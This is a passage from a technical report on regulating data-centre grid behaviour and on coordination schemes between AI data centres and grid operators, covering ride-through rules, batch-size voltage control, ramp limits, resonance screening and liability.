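By this measure, regulators are dealing with data centres about three times as fast as they dealt with inverters. That earlier experience probably helped, because engineers already had a way to write a voltage curve and test equipment against it. But the national rule for data centres will still need FERC's approval, and owners will need time to comply.

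### Why the rules take so long

Planners often lack the accurate models of data centres they need to work out which ride-through limits a grid requires. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) summarises what utilities told NERC in response to the September 2025 alert. Utilities lacked specific procedures for modelling and operating large loads and for testing them before they start operating. Some were waiting for their regional grid operator to act.

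Wharton (2026), in *Project 2026-02 Outreach*, says NERC left minimum ride-through limits to a second phase because they needed further technical work. This order makes some sense, since the first standards would require owners to disclose the settings that planners need for the second phase. But ERCOT set its limits while many sites' settings were still unknown, so the lack of this information can't fully explain NERC's delay.

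Voting by affected companies, another possible cause of delay, took little time in this case. Utilities, power producers and others vote on NERC's standards. In May 2026, Lauby set out a schedule with 45 days of comments, a ballot, 30 more days of comments, another ballot and a final ballot. NERC then shortened the first comment period to 30 days (NERC, 2026). The drafts went out on 19 August and had passed by 15 October.

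It may have had more influence on the content. Wharton's slides describe a strategy of reusing "industry-supported language" and leaving out technical details that are still changing. According to *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), NERC's April draft covered sites of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kV. After comments, NERC raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV, which leaves out many smaller sites that could still disconnect together.

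NERC's board can override a failed vote, and RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* describes how the board sent a rule to FERC without ballot approval. NERC is also reforming how it writes standards, but the reform may itself cause delays. Meier warned in August that two follow-up projects might not start on time, because NERC planned to retire the committee that authorises such work. One project would require owners to report unexpected disconnections and find their causes, and the other would require planners to study what happens when a cluster of sites disconnects.

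Authority over data centres is also divided. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets, while states regulate most sales to final customers, including those to most data centres. NERC can enforce standards only against companies on its register, which did not include data-centre owners when the losses occurred. In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads. A year later, FERC found that most of PJM's plan for curtailing such loads intruded on state authority. Texas avoids much of this dispute because ERCOT's grid lies within one state and is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction.

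Long-lived equipment delays the effect of a rule after it passes. NERC's July draft gave sites already in service three years to install half of the required disturbance recorders and until 1 January 2032, almost seven and a half years after the first Virginia event, to install the rest. Exempting existing sites from ride-through limits would have an even longer effect. If PJM added 30 GW of compliant load and left its existing 10 GW unchanged, the non-compliant load would be a quarter of the total and more than twice the July 2026 loss.

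A software update can change a site's behaviour soon after planners have studied it. After a short dip, for example, Schneider's new firmware returns a site to grid power in 0.3 seconds instead of about 11. Under NERC's draft, owners would update their models at least every 13 months and whenever they make a "qualified change". Each regional planning authority would define that term, so the same firmware update could require a new study in one region but not in another.

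### Is speed the problem?

There is a good argument that this difference in speed isn't the problem. For decades, grids have relied on protection that acts in milliseconds. Relays can respond to a fault without instructions from a market or an operator because engineers have already coordinated their settings with those of neighbouring relays. The transmission protection in Virginia worked correctly in both July events. Many data centres disconnected because they had similar settings, and the utility did not know those settings.

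NERC's time stamps for July 2024 support this argument. The third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, well within the typical dip counter's limit of three in a minute. Suppose Dominion had delayed all the reclosing attempts after the first by 45 seconds. The gap between each dip and the next but one would then have been:

| Dips compared | Actual gap | Gap with a 45-second delay |
|---|---|---|
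| First and third | 15.9 s | 60.9 s |
| Second and fourth | 20.7 s | 65.7 s |
| Third and fifth | 60.4 s | 60.4 s |
| Fourth and sixth | 60.4 s | 60.4 s |

No counter with the typical setting would have tripped, and the 1,260 MW that stayed off the grid for hours could have returned within seconds. The margin is thin, so a real design would need a longer delay. Sites with ordinary UPS units would still have disconnected briefly at each dip, and lines with only temporary faults would have taken longer to return to service. But the change would have slowed the grid's response rather than sped it up, and Dominion only needed to know about the counters to make it. In its review, NERC now advises utilities to consider sensitive loads when setting reclosing schemes.

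The 2026 recovery also suggests that the slower layers were fast enough for a loss of that size. Owens, who founded the energy-data platform AIxEnergy.io, notes that PJM reported no reliability impact and that Dominion said conditions returned to normal within minutes.

However, a faster response might have reduced the second wave of disconnections, which came 91 seconds after the fault, according to Dominion's log. Three capacitor banks opened between 91 and 125 seconds after the fault, and Dominion connected two reactors, which absorb reactive power and lower voltage, at about three and four minutes. If high voltage caused the second wave, as PJM believes, acting earlier could have prevented up to 1,099 MW of the loss. Higher voltage limits at the data centres could have done the same without a faster grid response.

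For fixed protection settings, the operational delay is mostly a reason to choose good settings in advance. The institutional delay is a more serious problem, because sites keep connecting with old settings while regulators decide on new ones. Cooper (2026), the chief executive of the energy-storage company ON.energy, argues in the opinion piece *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that firm rules need not slow the market. Cooper's evidence is that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to start operating in November, less than four months after it took effect. Cooper's company has a commercial interest in such rules, and the sites' developers must have planned for the standard before it was final. Even so, the example suggests that a published proposal can influence designs well before regulators approve it.

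### What adaptive agents would add

The effects described here are inferences, because no public evidence shows a learning system changing how a data centre responds to a voltage dip. The closest field example is the 100 MW site in Virginia, where the frequency of the power swings fell from 0.7 to 0.2 Hz without any known change to the electrical equipment. There is no sign that a learning agent was responsible.

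An adaptive agent could make a study out of date much sooner. Suppose a site's response to grid disturbances changes at random, on average $r$ times a year. The probability that a study is still accurate after $T$ years is

$$e^{-rT}$$

With an average of one change every five years, which might be realistic for fixed UPS settings, a study has about an 80% chance of still being accurate after 13 months. With two changes a year, the chance falls to 11%. If an agent retrains every month and its response changes each time, the chance is close to zero. These rates are invented, and many software updates would have no effect on the grid. But a reporting cycle that works well for protection settings could be almost useless for a controller that keeps learning.

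Planners would also learn less from disclosure if the site used a learned policy. A utility can read a voltage threshold of 0.85 per unit in a settings file and predict when the site will disconnect. A learned policy's decision might also depend on the computing backlog, the electricity price, the battery's charge, the temperature and the time of day. With ten levels for each of these five inputs and for voltage, there are a million combinations to test. A planner could not tell from the policy's parameter file which of them lead to a disconnection.

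A fixed limit can still constrain such an agent. If a separate device keeps the site connected whenever voltage is above 0.50 per unit, planners don't need to predict whether the learned policy would disconnect it in that range. The Texas limits apply to a site's behaviour at the grid connection, so they cover a site run by a learning controller as well as one that uses a fixed threshold. They would not cover everything the agent could do within the limits, such as changing its power draw at a rate that drives an oscillation.

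Adaptive software could also shorten part of the institutional delay. An owner might correct a harmful response at a hundred sites in one day with a software update, whereas replacing the sites' UPS units could take years. But an update could also spread a mistake to all hundred sites just as quickly.

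## Coordination that works at machine speed

Markets and regulators are too slow to act during a fast disturbance, so coordination at that speed has to follow terms that people agreed on beforehand. In the designs researchers have proposed, people set the limits and payments, and controllers act within them. The designs differ in what data centres and grid operators exchange, how often they exchange it, and who makes the final choice.

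| Design | What the two sides exchange | How often | Who makes the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload feedback | Voltage readings from the local network | Every second | The data centre's controller |
| Limits on load changes | The largest swing each site may cause | In advance, with updates when the grid changes | The grid operator |
| Screening before a training job | The job's size and step time, and the grid's natural rates | Once per job | The grid operator |
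| Joint adjustment of electrical response | The grid's impedance | Before each planning period or expected event | The data centre |

The four designs deal with slower voltage problems and with oscillations, but none handles the voltage dips that caused the Virginia load transfers. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) points out that a dip needs a response within milliseconds to seconds, and it calls for new control methods. For now, UPS settings and ride-through rules handle these dips.

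### Adjusting computing to local voltage

Chung and colleagues used their simulator, OpenG2G, to test whether data centres running AI services could keep voltage on a local network within 5% of normal. They controlled the batch size, the number of user requests a GPU processes together. A larger batch produces more text per second and uses more power, but each user waits longer between words. Reducing the batch size when voltage is low cuts demand and raises voltage without stopping the service.

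The paper compares three controllers, each acting once a second. The simplest is a fixed proportional rule, which finds the worst voltage violation on the network and changes the batch size in proportion to it. With the paper's settings, a voltage 0.01 per unit below the limit halves the target batch size every two seconds.

The second controller uses online feedback optimisation, which keeps a running penalty $\lambda$ for each voltage limit. For a lower limit $V_{\min}$, the update is

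$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_t + \rho\,(V_{\min} - V_t)\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of each update. The penalty grows for as long as voltage stays too low. The controller then takes a small step that balances these penalties against throughput and users' waiting time. It needs curves that relate batch size to power and speed, and it estimates how the site's power affects voltage by making small test changes.

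The third is a neural network trained by trial and error over two to five million simulated steps. It raises or lowers the batch size of each AI model by one level, or leaves it unchanged. A single learned policy controls all the data centres on a network, while the other two methods run separately at each site.

Chung and colleagues tested the controllers on three standard networks, using 50 one-hour scenarios for each. The first number in each cell is the voltage violation, which is the sum of each deviation beyond the limit multiplied by its duration. For example, 0.01 per unit beyond the limit for 100 seconds counts as 1. The second number is throughput in millions of tokens (word fragments) per second.

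| Controller | One data centre, 13 buses | Two data centres, 34 buses | Four data centres, 123 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (batch size fixed at 128) | 19.52 / 5.25 | 14.56 / 1.30 | 35.15 / 1.46 |
| Fixed proportional rule | 1.39 / 4.11 | 7.88 / 1.11 | 29.70 / 1.20 |
| Learned policy | 1.62 / 4.43 | 5.81 / 1.35 | 10.64 / 1.51 |
| Online feedback optimisation | 1.04 / 4.17 | 2.62 / 1.24 | 5.74 / 1.60 |

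Online feedback optimisation removed 82% to 95% of the violation. On the two smaller networks, the learned policy had 6% and 9% more throughput but left about 1.6 and 2.2 times as much violation. This is probably because its training objective penalises the square of each violation, which makes the penalty for small violations very low. On the 13-bus network, the penalty for a violation of 0.001 per unit at one point equals the reward for raising one model's output by 10% of its maximum. Under online feedback optimisation, the penalty keeps growing while a violation lasts, so even a small violation eventually outweighs throughput if it persists.

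The throughput advantage is uncertain, though. The learned policy's results varied across five training runs by more than the gap between the two methods. The 4.17 in the table also matches a different setting from the one Chung and colleagues say they used. At the stated setting, their parameter sweep gives 4.61, higher than the learned policy's average.

The tests favoured both of the more complex methods. Chung and colleagues kept only scenarios in which online feedback optimisation could remove at least 70% of the violation, and picked the best version of each learned policy using the same 50 scenarios.

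With four data centres, the fixed rule removed only 16% of the violation. All four sites respond to the same worst readings, so they adjust together even if only one of them is near the problem. The rule also subtracts the worst high-voltage violation from the worst low-voltage one. If one part of the network is 0.02 per unit too low while another is 0.02 too high, the two cancel and no site responds. Half of the scenarios on this network included both kinds of violation, though not necessarily at the same time.

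The data centre's owner sets how much weight the controller gives to throughput, so these methods leave the conflict of interest in place. On the 13-bus network, raising that weight a hundredfold increased average throughput from 4.61 to 10.40 million tokens per second, while average violation rose only from 1.04 to 1.23. But in one scenario the paper examines in detail, the same change made the violation 21 times as large. An owner who expects no payment for voltage support would choose the higher weight, and other customers on the network would bear the risk of large violations.

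Paying for more support may not produce it either. When Chung and colleagues raised the learned policy's voltage weight from 1,000 to 5,000, violation fell from 2.46 to 1.28, but it rose to 1.65 at a weight of 10,000.

The paper does not test what happens when communication fails. If a voltage reading froze just below the lower limit, the penalty in online feedback optimisation would keep growing, and the controller would keep cutting the batch size until it reached the minimum. This would not happen if the controller ignored readings older than a set age.

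A software change can also leave a data centre unable to deliver the flexibility it promised. With one large model stored at 16-bit precision, online feedback optimisation reduced violation about a hundredfold. With the faster 8-bit version, it only halved violation, because the GPUs used more power even at small batch sizes. An owner could switch versions for ordinary business reasons and lose most of the flexibility the site had sold.

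### Limits on how a load may change

A grid operator can tell a site which changes in demand are acceptable and let the owner manage the workload. Gupta and Kekatos (2026) take this approach in *Designing grid-aware dynamic specifications for large data center loads*, which Natarajan and colleagues describe as deriving frequency-security specifications for data centres.

Ko and Zhu (2026), in *Grid-Aware Assessment of Forced Oscillations from Spatially Distributed Large Loads*, show how to calculate such a limit when several sites swing at once. If every site gets the same limit, the largest safe swing is

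$$P_{\max} = \frac{\Delta f_{\max}}{\displaystyle\max_{\omega,\,b}\ \sum_{\ell}\sum_{m} |c_m|\,|H_{b\ell}(m\omega)|}$$

Here $\Delta f_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable frequency deviation. $H_{b\ell}$ is how far frequency at point $b$ moves for each megawatt of swing at site $\ell$, and $c_m$ is the strength of the swing's component at $m$ times the basic rate $\omega$. The formula uses the worst rate and the worst point on the grid, and assumes that all the sites' effects add up there.

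Suppose a swing of 1 MW at site A moves frequency at the worst-affected point on the grid by 0.05 millihertz (mHz), while the same swing at site B moves it by 0.15 mHz. Under Ko and Zhu's limit of 20 mHz, each site may swing by 100 MW, for a total of 200 MW. If B's limit is lowered to 40 MW, A can swing by 280 MW, for a total of 320 MW. Ko and Zhu find that moving swings to less sensitive places can make oscillations much smaller. But B's owner must then pay for more smoothing because of the site's location, and so has reason to refuse unless A's owner pays for the larger swing A is allowed.

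The limit also depends on whether the sites swing in step. If seven equally placed sites do, their combined effect is seven times that of one site. With random timing, the typical effect is only $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, times as large as that of one site. Ko and Zhu calculate limits for both cases. The looser limit would fail if one company ran a single training job across several of the sites, because their timing would no longer be random.

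Training jobs on the same site can also synchronise. Many pause to save a checkpoint, a copy of their progress, and their power use falls while they do. In *Data Center Load Accommodation under QoS and Checkpoint-Induced Frequency Security Constraints* (2026), a schedule that considered only service quality broke two of the three frequency limits. The optimiser fixed this mainly by staggering the checkpoints, with a much smaller reduction in the load the grid could accept.

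Some grid operators already limit how fast large loads may change. Ko and Zhu cite limits of 10 to 60 MW per minute at operators including Finland's Fingrid and the Alberta Electric System Operator. The effect on AI training depends on how the operator measures the change. A site that swings by 50 MW every second can finish each minute where it started, so it would pass a test that compares one minute with the next. If the operator instead enforces 60 MW per minute as no more than 1 MW in any second, a job with two-second steps could swing by only about 1 MW.

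A single ramp-rate limit isn't enough, because a change that is safe for a few seconds may be too large if it continues. *Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (2026) therefore sets separate limits for a sudden step, a ramp of a given length, and a pause followed by a restart. The last limit matters because the restart may come while frequency is still recovering from the pause. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (2026) calculates a limit for each swing frequency based on the fatigue it causes in generator shafts.

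Ko and Zhu say that no generally accepted limit on load fluctuations exists yet. CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (June 2026) lists limits on slow and fast cycling among the subjects still under evaluation.

A limit set in advance keeps working if communication fails, so it is more robust than second-by-second control. But it can become unsafe if losing a power line or generator makes the grid more sensitive. A site could also understate its power swings when it applies, though a fast meter at the grid connection would reveal this once the site was running.

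### Screening a training job before it starts

A training job's step time determines how often its power swings, so an operator can check for resonance before the job begins. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, turn the usual calculation around. They start with the largest acceptable frequency deviation and work out how many GPUs may run in step:

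$$N^* = \frac{4\pi E\,\Delta f_{\max}\sqrt{(f_k^2-f^2)^2+(2\zeta f_k f)^2}}{B^2 f_0\, f\, a}$$

The job's power draw swings at rate $f$, and the grid naturally oscillates at rate $f_k$ with damping ratio $\zeta$. $E$ measures the energy stored in the rotors of the two groups of generators that swing against each other, and $B$ is the share of the oscillation that appears in the data centre's area. The grid's normal frequency is $f_0$, and each GPU adds a swing of $a$ watts. The operator knows the grid values from planning studies, and the owner supplies the GPU count and step time. If the job has more than $N^*$ GPUs, the owner has to change the step time or use a smaller cluster.

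Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to a standard 39-bus grid with a natural rate of 0.6 Hz, or one swing every 1.67 seconds. They allowed a deviation of 50 mHz and assumed that the GPUs compute for 80% of each step. At 3% damping, the limit for a job with 1.67-second steps is 66,900 GPUs, and at 5% it is 111,500. A job that splits its time evenly between computing and waiting has a stronger swing at the basic rate, which lowers the 3% limit to 39,300.

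A job with 100,000 GPUs would therefore fail the check at 3% damping. In simulation, the frequency deviation it caused exceeded the 50 mHz limit after 9.8 seconds and settled at about 75 mHz. Lengthening the step time from 1.67 to 2.5 seconds reduced the deviation to 10 mHz without new hardware. An even longer step is not always safer, because at about 3.3 seconds, twice the job's step rate matches the grid's natural rate. This job has to avoid step times of 1.61 to 1.72 seconds and 3.27 to 3.40 seconds.

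Owners can change the step time by adjusting the batch size or combining several batches before the GPUs exchange results. Chaudhary and colleagues say this has no hardware cost but acknowledge that it may slow training.

The GPU allowance depends heavily on the acceptable frequency deviation. With the 20 mHz limit that Ko and Zhu use, the worst-case allowance at 3% damping would fall from 66,900 to about 26,800 GPUs. The choice between these limits depends on how much risk is acceptable.

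Checking each site separately could also miss their combined effect. Two clusters of 50,000 GPUs in the same area are each below the 66,900 limit, but if they swing in step, they have the same effect on the grid as the 100,000-GPU job that failed. An operator would have to track how much of the limit remains for each natural rate and deduct every job it approves.

Natural rates also change. In Krajacic and colleagues' simulations, the most damaging rate fell by about 8% as the load's swing grew. A similar change here would move the resonant step time by about 0.15 seconds, more than the width of the first range to avoid. Damping can change during a job that runs for weeks. A 100,000-GPU job approved at 5% damping would exceed its limit once damping fell below about 4.5%. If the operator could not then reach the owner, the job would keep running under an approval that was no longer valid.

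Measurements can reveal a false step time, but probably too late to prevent the oscillation. Ordinary frequency analysis needs about 50 seconds of data to separate a 0.60 Hz swing from a 0.58 Hz one, and the resonant job passed its limit in less than ten seconds. An operator could require a short trial with a small part of the cluster before approving the full job.

### Adjusting a site's electrical response together

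The faster oscillations caused by power electronics need a different kind of check, because they can grow without any regular swing in the workload. In the framework from *Data Center Control Against Sub-Synchronous Resonance*, the grid operator sends the data centre an estimate of the grid's impedance, which describes how strongly voltage there reacts to current at each frequency. The data centre knows how its own impedance changes with workload. It combines the two into a safety margin:

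$$M(P) = \min_{\omega}\ \left|\,1 + \frac{Z_{\text{dc}}(\omega, P)}{Z_{\text{grid}}(\omega)}\,\right|$$

When this margin reaches zero at some frequency $\omega$, an oscillation at that frequency can sustain itself. The framework divides the margin by its value at the grid's normal frequency and treats a ratio above 0.2 as safe. The data centre then chooses the power level $P$ that best balances a larger margin against a small change to its planned workload.

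The researchers simulated one power converter supplying a server with eight GPUs. These are some of the margins they found:

| Grid | 800 W | 2,060 W | 2,480 W | 3,040 W | 3,460 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (12 millihenries) | 0.095 | 0.243 | 0.172 | 0.157 | 0.277 |
| Medium (7 millihenries) | 0.103 | 0.271 | 0.229 | 0.262 | 0.402 |
| Strong (2 millihenries) | 0.107 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.457 |

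As in the UPS model described earlier, cutting the load can make the system less stable. On the weak grid, reducing a server's load from 3,040 to 800 watts lowers the stability margin from 0.157 to 0.095. The controller instead raised the load to about 3,520 watts, which increased the margin by 0.133. When the load started at 2,060 watts, the controller made a modest cut.

This could contradict an instruction from the grid operator. If a 100 MW site responded in the same proportion, it would add about 16 MW of load to prevent an oscillation, perhaps while the operator was paying customers to use less. The site and the operator would need to agree which instruction takes priority.

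In the table, a server using 2,480 watts is safe on the medium grid but not on the weak one. If nearby generators shut down, as they did before Dominion's 14.7 Hz oscillation, and the data centre never receives the update, it will go on treating its workload as safe.

An inaccurate report would have a similar effect, whether it came from an outdated grid model or a data centre's faulty estimate of its own impedance. The framework uses a neural network for that estimate because full circuit simulations take minutes to hours. The network produces an estimate in about two milliseconds, but its average error is about 20%. The impedance at one site also includes that of its neighbours, so two sites that adjust at the same time may both be using outdated values. The simulation of a single converter can't show how serious this would be.

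### What a binding version needs

All four designs rely on accurate information and on each side doing what it promised. A binding agreement has to specify what happens when either fails. Real grids already have some of the necessary parts:

| Part | In use | Missing or pending |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default | Relays that act without communication; PG&E's pilot, which returns sites to a fixed limit | A tested way for many sites to fall back without all moving together |
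| Trusted measurement | Dominion's own meters at 51 data centres | NERC's recorder standard, which awaits FERC approval |
| A limit the optimiser cannot override | ERCOT's contracted frequency relays; ramp limits built into some GPUs | An accepted limit on regular power swings |
| Liability | Penalties in capacity contracts; disconnection under the Texas ride-through rule | A way to divide responsibility when several sites cause harm together |

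A safe default is what a controller does when messages stop or make no sense. ASHRAE, an engineering society for building systems, notes that batteries and other inverter-based equipment can meet ride-through requirements without communication, while demand response usually depends on messages. No single default suits every problem, because cutting load helps when voltage is low but can worsen a fast oscillation. If a shared communication link failed and 20 sites each cut 50 MW at once, the grid would lose 1,000 MW of load. The default therefore has to be gradual, and sites should start at different times.

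Data centres also have to reconnect safely. Alkhudaydi and Cui (2026), in *Safe Reconnection Time for Large-Scale Data Center Loads*, study the risk that a UPS reconnects a data centre while the grid is still settling. A quick return helps to correct the power surplus created when the site disconnected, but a badly timed return could disturb the generators again. The ride-through rules set deadlines for recovery, so grid operators need to check that those deadlines are safe for their networks.

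The operator needs a meter at the grid connection that the data centre's software cannot alter. Power readings from the GPUs leave out cooling, batteries and losses, and they come from the data centre, which has an interest in the result. The meter must also take several readings a second to check a limit on training swings, and many more to check one on oscillations above 5 Hz. EPRI is developing Flex MOSAIC, a common way to describe and evaluate what a flexible site can do. This would make sites' commitments easier to compare, but an operator would still need to test a site again after a major software change.

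A hard limit has to sit outside the software that pursues throughput. In OpenG2G, the controllers can't choose a batch size outside the permitted range, but they can break the voltage limits, which count only as penalties. A separate device could enforce a ramp limit by replacing the power level an optimiser requests, $P^{\text{req}}$, with

$$P_{t+1} = \min\bigl(P_t + r\,\Delta t,\ \max(P_t - r\,\Delta t,\ P^{\text{req}})\bigr)$$

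where $r$ is the largest permitted rate of change and $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions. The optimiser can ask for anything, but grid demand moves by at most $r\,\Delta t$. The device needs a large battery or another load to do this, because it cannot make servers use power after a job has crashed. The limit also needs an exception for emergencies in which the grid operator wants the load to disconnect at once.

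Whoever controlled the information or equipment that failed should be liable. The grid operator would be liable for an outdated impedance value, and the data centre's owner for a false step time or an unreported software change. The owner could recover the cost from a software vendor under the contract between them. Without these liability terms, each side could blame the other's controller after an event, and neither could easily prove its case.

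When several sites cause harm together, the cost is harder to divide. Ko and Zhu's sum could be used to divide it, since it gives each site's contribution to the frequency deviation. In the two-site example, A's swing of 280 MW contributes 14 mHz and B's swing of 40 MW contributes 6 mHz, so A would bear 70% of the cost and B 30%. This split assumes that both sites swing at the worst rate and in step. If they don't, the operator needs synchronised recordings from both sites to work out what each contributed.
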